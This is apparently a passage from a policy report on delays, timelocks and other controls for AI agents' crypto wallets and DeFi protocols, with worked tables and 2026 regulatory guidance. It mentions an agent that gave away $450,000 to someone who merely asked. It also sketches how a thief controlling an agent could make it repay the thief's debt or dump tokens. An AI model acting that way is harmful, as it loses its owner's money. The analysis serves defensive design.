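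Chaos Labs' automated updates to Aave stopped on 8 April, and changes then needed signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that develops Aave. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* proposes new automation for the bond-like tokens that would publish and apply each update in a single transaction, leaving no time for a veto. LlamaRisk relies instead on public formulas and small steps. In its tests on past prices, a single update could lower a token's price by at most 0.1%, far less than the 2.85% error in March. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) reports that the system was on Ethereum by August, awaiting a vote to activate it.

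### Actions that should not wait

Some actions reduce risk, and delaying them can cause the loss that the delay is meant to prevent. These include cancelling a queued payment, revoking an agent's permissions, withdrawing a deposit from a protocol under attack, and adding collateral to a loan close to liquidation.

The Aave proposal for manual changes includes an exemption of this kind, which lets the Protocol Guardian immediately cut a token's deposit or borrowing limit to 1. This stops new activity but leaves existing loans alone. A uniform one-day wait would be a bad idea because it would have delayed the March repair, and Aave would have kept using the wrong price until the next day.

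Emergency actions can be slow to reverse. During the March incident, Aave cut the wstETH borrowing limits in the two affected markets from 180,000 and 70,000 tokens to 1 each. Four days later, ACI and Chaos Labs' *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) asked token holders to restore them. The ordinary manual process lets a limit double every three days, so restoring the 180,000 limit would have taken 18 steps and more than seven weeks.

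A malicious person with this emergency power could stop borrowing in seconds and leave everyone else to organise a vote. They could demand a ransom, or bet beforehand that the price of Aave's token would fall. Nobody appears to have misused Aave's exemption in this way. A freeze on new loans does limited damage, but the power to freeze withdrawals would be more dangerous.

For an agent's wallet, the larger risk is that a theft can look like a safe action. Aave, for example, lets anyone repay another person's loan. If an agent can repay loans without waiting, a thief who controls it can make it repay the thief's own debt, and the thief can then withdraw their collateral. If withdrawals are exempt from the delay, a thief who can choose the receiving address can send the money to themselves. Selling risky tokens for dollars reduces the owner's exposure, but it is also a theft if the thief buys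 them for almost nothing.

The contract should therefore check who benefits from a transaction. It could exempt repayments of the owner's loan and withdrawals to an address the owner chose in advance, but a change to that address would have to wait. Any sale exempt from the delay would need a minimum price based on an independent source. Without one, an attacker could push down the price on a small exchange, make the owner's loan appear at risk, and buy the tokens the agent rushed to sell.

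An owner who plans to exempt "safe" actions should first decide whose safety counts, because a change that protects one party can endanger another. LlamaRisk's new system limits how far each update can lower a token's price but does not limit increases in the same way, because a higher price only makes borrowers safer. If the price is too high, however, people can borrow more than their collateral is worth, which puts lenders at risk. The Agent Hub's range check still applies to both increases and decreases, so lenders have some protection.

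### Delays compared with other controls

Caps, allowlists and delays all act on the agent's wallet. Two other proposals act on the protocol or the token instead.

Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet proposed a standard for circuit breakers, ERC-7265, in 2023, according to Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* (2023). A protocol that uses it limits how much of each token can leave within a set period. QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks* recommends setting this limit as a percentage so that it grows with the protocol. Once withdrawals exceed the limit, the protocol either rejects further ones or holds the tokens and pays them out later.

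Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and has a circuit breaker that trips once 10% has left within four hours. A thief could take at most $10 million before it tripped. The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* reports Bank's claim that most of the money could then be recovered. That depends on how the protocol handles withdrawals after the breaker trips. If it queues them, somebody has to decide which ones are genuine before it pays them out, and if it only rejects them for a few hours, the thief can try again. Honest depositors who rush to leave after a rumour would also trip the breaker, and a large depositor could trip it deliberately to trap everyone else's money.

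Unlike a timelock, the breaker makes nobody wait unless it trips. It protects an agent's deposits in the protocol but does not cover payments from the agent's own wallet. When it trips, it also blocks the agent's own withdrawals.

*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022) proposes tokens whose transfers can be reversed for a short time. The sender presents evidence to a group of judges and asks them to freeze the disputed tokens. The judges vote, keeping their votes secret until enough are in, and a contract carries out the decision. If the recipient has passed some of the tokens on, the contract calculates how much each later holder owes. A similar rule for unique digital items returns the item to its previous owner.

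Such a token would give an owner more time to notice a loss, but the recipient couldn't be sure of keeping a payment until the dispute period ended. A careful seller would wait until then to ship the goods. The judges also need to be paid and protected from bribery, which the proposal describes as key design problems. The judges might not have helped Lobstar Wilde, since the agent had voluntarily sent its $450,000 to someone who had only asked for money. The scheme also works only for tokens that use the standard, which excludes ether.

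Consider three ways in which the owner of an agent's wallet could lose money. The wallet holds $200,000 of its own, and the agent has also deposited money in a lending protocol:

| Control | A thief using the agent's key sends $200,000 to a new address in 100 payments | The agent pays a regular supplier $50,000 instead of $500 | An attacker drains the lending protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $5,000 per payment | No help, as each payment is $2,000 | Blocks it | No help |
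| Limit of $5,000 per 24 hours | Stops the theft after $4,000 | Blocks it | No help |
| Allowlist of recipients | Blocks it | Lets it through | No help |
| 24-hour delay on everything | Stops it if a guardian cancels in time | Stops it if a guardian notices | Slows the agent's own escape |
| Circuit breaker in the protocol | No help | No help | Limits the loss |
| Reversible tokens | May recover the money | May recover the money | May recover the money |

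For this owner, the allowlist and the 24-hour limit provide most of the protection, even if no guardian responds. A delay is most useful for the exceptions: a payment above the limit, a new recipient, or an increase in the limit itself. Routine payments could then go through at once. A thief with the agent's key could still send up to $5,000 a day, but only to the owner's regular suppliers.

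## Could delays be required across decentralised finance?

Nobody could impose a delay on every DeFi transaction. Wallet makers, protocols, token issuers and governments can each delay the transactions they control, but an agent or its operator can often avoid the delay by switching to something that party doesn't control. Financial regulators discussed AI agents at length in 2026 and mostly asked for human approval of risky actions, which is stricter than a delay.

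### Who could impose a delay?

A delay works only at a point that a payment has to pass through. Das (2026), in *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, calls the system that finally moves the money the settlement sink, and adds: "If that component can be skipped, it is not the sink." The document is one inventor's draft for an internet payment standard, but its test is useful for comparing the parties that might impose a delay:

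| Who imposes it | What they can delay | How an agent or its operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet owner | Everything sent from the owner's smart account | Use money at another address |
| Wallet maker | Accounts created with its software | Switch wallets, or edit the code if it is open source |
| DeFi protocol | Deposits, withdrawals or trades in its own contracts | Use a rival protocol, or a copy without the delay |
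| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its own token | Pay in another token |
| Blockchain | Every transaction on that network | Move to another network |
| Government | Whatever identifiable companies and people control | Use foreign or self-run software |

The owner is in the strongest position to require a delay. If all the money is in a smart account with a timelock and the agent has no other key to it, the agent cannot avoid the wait. A wallet maker could turn such a delay on by default, which would probably protect many people who never change their settings. Owners who want speed could still move their money to a faster wallet, though they would have to wait out the delay once to do so.

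A protocol can make everyone wait to withdraw, but people may avoid the wait by selling their claims. Ethereum limits how much staked ether can leave each day, so stakers sometimes wait for weeks. Holders of stETH, the staked-ether token involved in Aave's March incident, can avoid that queue by selling the token, usually at a small discount. If a protocol let people transfer withdrawal claims, a thief could sell a stolen one in the same way.

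A stablecoin issuer could impose delays on many agents at once, since nearly all the activity in Keyrock's count of agent payments was in USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, can upgrade its code and could in principle make large transfers wait. But this would break much of DeFi, because swaps and flash loans have to finish within a single transaction. To avoid that, Circle would have to exempt exchanges and lenders. A thief could then swap stolen USDC for ether on an exempt exchange and send the ether anywhere without a delay.

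Adding a delay to Ethereum would require most of the people who run its computers to install new software, and those who disagreed could refuse. Some refused when Ethereum rolled back its ledger in 2016, and they kept the original running as Ethereum Classic. A network where one company orders the transactions can add a delay faster, as Arbitrum did when it introduced one of 200 milliseconds.

Governments can regulate companies most easily. Allen and colleagues point to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, which treated businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it. A law could similarly require companies that sell agent wallets to include a delay. This would probably prevent some accidents like Lobstar Wilde's, but would do little to stop someone who runs an agent on their own computer to commit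 fraud.

### Telling an agent from a person

If a delay is to apply only to AI agents, somebody has to identify them. A blockchain receives a signed message, and the signature looks the same whether a person, a simple program or a language model initiated the transaction.

Banks know much more about their customers than decentralised finance protocols do, and they still have trouble telling AI agents from people. In October 2026, Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* reported that some US customers had given AI agents their usernames and passwords, which made the agents harder to distinguish from people. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cited a banking source who told Reuters that banks usually spot and block the agents' transactions, but cannot automatically call them unauthorised if the customer shared the password voluntarily.

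One option is to register agents. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for public registries of agents' identities and reputations. It also suggests that regulators consider "know your agent" rules, which would link each financial agent to a legally responsible person or company. A registry can show that a listed address belongs to an agent, but an unlisted address might belong to one too. If only registered agents had to wait, many operators would not register.

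The registry could offer benefits for registering, such as higher spending limits or cheaper insurance. A protocol could also reject every unregistered address, but then people would have to register too.

Another option is attestation, in which special hardware certifies that a particular program produced a particular output. An operator could use it to prove that its agent runs software with a built-in delay, and a vault could require that proof from anyone who manages its money. This works for operators who are willing to disclose their agents, but it does not help to identify other agents, because no certificate can prove that a person made a decision without AI. Someone could also pass a test for humans and then give the key to an agent, just as the bank customers shared their passwords.

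Requiring delays for everyone would avoid the problem of telling agents from humans, but it would also delay liquidators and the traders who correct prices. It would make more sense to base the rule on the type of transaction, so that an agent would gain nothing by pretending to be human. A $450,000 transfer to an unfamiliar address warrants review whoever sends it, and so does a change to a vault's rules.

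### The objection from open access

Many DeFi users would oppose a compulsory delay on principle. Allen and colleagues describe crypto as partly a cultural movement that values building without permission and avoiding trusted intermediaries. Its developers also aim for censorship resistance, which means that people can still use a blockchain even if some of those running it try to block them.

This objection is convincing if someone the owner has not chosen can cancel transactions. A compulsory guardian would have time to read each payment and the power to stop it. A government could order the guardian to block donations to an opposition party, for example. If only the owner and people the owner has chosen can cancel, nobody gains this power. The owner still loses time, and may lose privacy if the announcement is public.

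Supporters can reply that a voluntary delay restricts only the owner who installs it, and that the owner is using the control over their own money that DeFi promises. This is a good answer when the owner would bear the loss, as with Lobstar Wilde, but not when other people would. An owner who profits from an agent's pyramid scheme has no reason to delay the agent's transactions. Depositors in a vault cannot put a timelock on its manager, although they can choose a vault that already has one.

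The case for requiring delays is therefore stronger for vaults that hold other people's money than for personal wallets. Such a rule may also suit DeFi's values. Allen and colleagues note that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only", which often means a few people hold keys that can change the project's rules. Delaying their changes would limit their power and give everyone else time to leave.

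### What regulators asked for in 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published draft guidance in June. It suggested that firms require human approval for high-risk actions by AI agents, such as transactions above a certain size, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). In the final version, published on 15 October, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also withdrew its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

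In its final guidance, the FSB also warns that an agent's actions can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). This is a reason to check individual transactions as well as review the agent once at the start. But the FSB wrote the guidance for financial institutions, so it does not cover someone who runs an agent from their own wallet.

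Davidovic and Tourpe also call for human approval of high-risk or high-value transactions, and for kill switches that can stop an agent before a payment becomes final. They propose separating the AI that decides what to pay from a layer of fixed rules that decides whether the payment may go ahead. This layer would check each payment against a mandate, a signed statement that discloses in advance what the agent may do, but not its individual payments. A timelock would fit in the same layer, though they do not suggest one.

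The Bank of England has been more doubtful about approval. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, argued in June that relying on a person to oversee every action an agent takes was probably unrealistic. In the same speech, *Agents of change*, she asked whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* interpreted the speech as a possible shift towards rules specific to AI agents, after the Bank had said for years that existing rules were enough.

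Breeden's doubt about approval could be an argument for delays, because a person would then need to act only when something looked wrong. But Breeden did not propose a delay, and neither did Davidovic and Tourpe. The news reports on the FSB's guidance do not mention a fixed wait or public notice of agents' transactions.

The crypto industry has not asked for a mandatory delay. A report by the exchange Bitget and the security firm SlowMist, which Crypto Valley Journal summarises, contrasts blockchains with the slower settlement of conventional markets, but it recommends simulations, narrow permissions and constant monitoring instead of a waiting period.

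### Checks on trading algorithms and bank agents

Conventional markets already require controls on automated trading, but without a waiting period. In the United States and the European Union, firms must automatically check orders before they reach an exchange and block those that are too large or implausibly priced. These checks take a fraction of a second and are more like a spending cap in a smart account than a timelock.

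Davidovic and Tourpe point out that the emergency stops used in algorithmic trading rely on regulated intermediaries, central control and clear responsibility. An agent that calls a DeFi exchange directly has no broker, so any check has to be in its wallet or in the exchange's contract. An attacker who triggers a badly designed kill switch can also stop everyone's payments. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore recommend spreading control among several parties and trying limited measures before a full shutdown.

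Das proposes a comparable check for payments by agents. A set of rules approves one exact amount and recipient, and the system that moves the money then confirms that nothing has changed. A payment above a set ceiling needs further approval. In the draft's example, the approval expires after ten seconds, partly so that a payment cannot wait overnight and go through after the recipient has been added to a list of risky accounts. A 24-hour delay creates this problem, so a timelock should check the recipient again just before execution.

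Das would let payment companies make the check optional at first, so that older systems keep working. This would make the check easier to introduce, but a hijacked agent could avoid it by using the old route until the company closed that route. While the check is optional, it does not meet the draft's definition of a check at the settlement sink.

Several US banks have chosen a simpler solution and kept outside agents away from their customers' money:

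- Morgan Stanley has blocked third-party agents from its platforms, although it had not seen any rogue ones.
- Citi does not let them log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, but customers can share some information through approved companies.
- Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to make sure that a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

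Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, so the banks' restrictions are mainly precautions. The banks may also have a commercial motive. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* notes that agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay higher interest, which would deprive banks of cheap deposits.

The owner of a crypto wallet can copy the banks' approach by letting an agent view the balance and suggest transactions without giving it a key. Nobody can force all owners to do this, because no company controls access to the blockchain the way a bank controls access to its accounts.

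### When many agents sell at once

One argument for a compulsory rule is that agents might together cause harm that no single owner has a reason to prevent. If many agents rely on similar models, one piece of news could make them all sell at once, and the fall in price could then make others sell.

There is little evidence about this yet. The FSB's consultation report found few signs that financial firms were using generative AI for fully autonomous trading, and Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In April the Bank of England told lawmakers it was working with other countries to test how agents might herd, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden later said the Bank was experimenting with simulations, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International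 Settlements, to find out which design features cause agents to herd.

A simple example shows what a delay might do. Take the exchange pool from the front-running example, with 1,000 ETH and 4,000,000 USDC, and suppose that ten agents each decide to sell 20 ETH at 10:00 on Monday. Trading fees are left out:

| Rule | When the agents sell | Effect on the pool's price |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | Monday, 10:00 | Falls 31%, from $4,000 to $2,778 |
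| 24 hours for everyone | Tuesday, 10:00 | Falls 31%, unless buyers arrive or owners cancel |
| A different wait for each agent | At ten separate times | Falls 3.9% each time, if other traders restore the price in between |

A fixed delay postpones the first wave of sales without spreading it out. Advance notice may attract buyers, but it may also encourage other traders to sell first. A random delay would spread out the sales. It would help much less if the news were genuinely bad, because other traders would have no reason to bring the price back up.

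The fixed delay is more useful against later waves of selling. Suppose the first fall in prices prompts a second group of agents to sell, and their sales prompt a third. Without a delay, all three groups could sell within minutes. If each group has to wait 24 hours after deciding to sell, the sales take three days, and people have time to step in.

But delaying every transaction, including deposits of extra collateral, could make a crash worse. More loans would be liquidated because borrowers could not add collateral in time, and if the liquidators sold the seized ether, its price would fall further and endanger other loans. A compulsory delay would need to exempt collateral deposits, as a delay on a single wallet would.

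Delays can also add up when one payment depends on another. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that waiting for human approval could leave firms short of cash and less protected against price changes. Suppose company A's agent pays B, B needs that money to pay C, and C needs it to pay D. If each payment waits 24 hours, and B and C announce theirs only after the money arrives, D gets paid after three days. B and C could announce their payments early so that the waits overlap, but if A then cancelled, both later payments would fail.

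SUERF's *From prompts to payments*, a policy brief on AI agents that manage large payments between banks, recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as managing queues of non-urgent payments, and keeping people closely involved. A compulsory delay would also do the least damage to such tasks.

### When a queue starts a run

A public queue of withdrawals could cause a run, in which depositors rush to take out their money because they expect others to do so. Suppose a vault holds $100 million, of which $20 million is available immediately and the rest is out on loan. Depositors must announce a withdrawal 24 hours ahead, and the vault pays them in the order of their announcements. If the queue shows withdrawals of $15 million, everyone can see that only $5 million is left for whoever comes next, so depositors have reason to join the queue even if nothing is wrong with the vault.

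The right to cancel makes this worse. If it costs almost nothing to announce a withdrawal and cancel it, cautious depositors will announce one at the first sign of trouble. AI agents that watch the queue could do so within seconds. But the delay also gives the vault's manager a day to call in loans or find a lender. Without it, depositors could withdraw the first $20 million within minutes. They might panic in that case too, because anyone can usually see how much money a DeFi protocol has available.

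No run on a DeFi protocol is known to have started with a queue of delayed withdrawals, but money market funds offer some indirect evidence. These funds invest in short-term debt and aim to let investors withdraw their money at a stable value. In *From money market funds to stablecoins*, Schnabel (2026) compares them with stablecoins and warns that private forms of money can increase risks to financial stability.

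From 2014, US rules allowed some of these funds to suspend withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. The US securities regulator removed this power in 2023, partly because it seemed to have encouraged investors to leave early in March 2020, before a fund could stop them. A suspension is harsher than a 24-hour wait, and these investors were not AI agents, but the episode suggests that a measure meant to slow withdrawals can speed them up if investors expect it.

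A vault could reduce the rush by paying the same fraction of every withdrawal announced on the same day. If depositors announced withdrawals of $60 million and only $20 million was available, each would get a third of the amount they requested at once and the rest as borrowers repaid their loans. Nobody would gain by announcing earlier that day, but depositors would still have a reason to announce that day if they expected the money to run out before the next day's payments.
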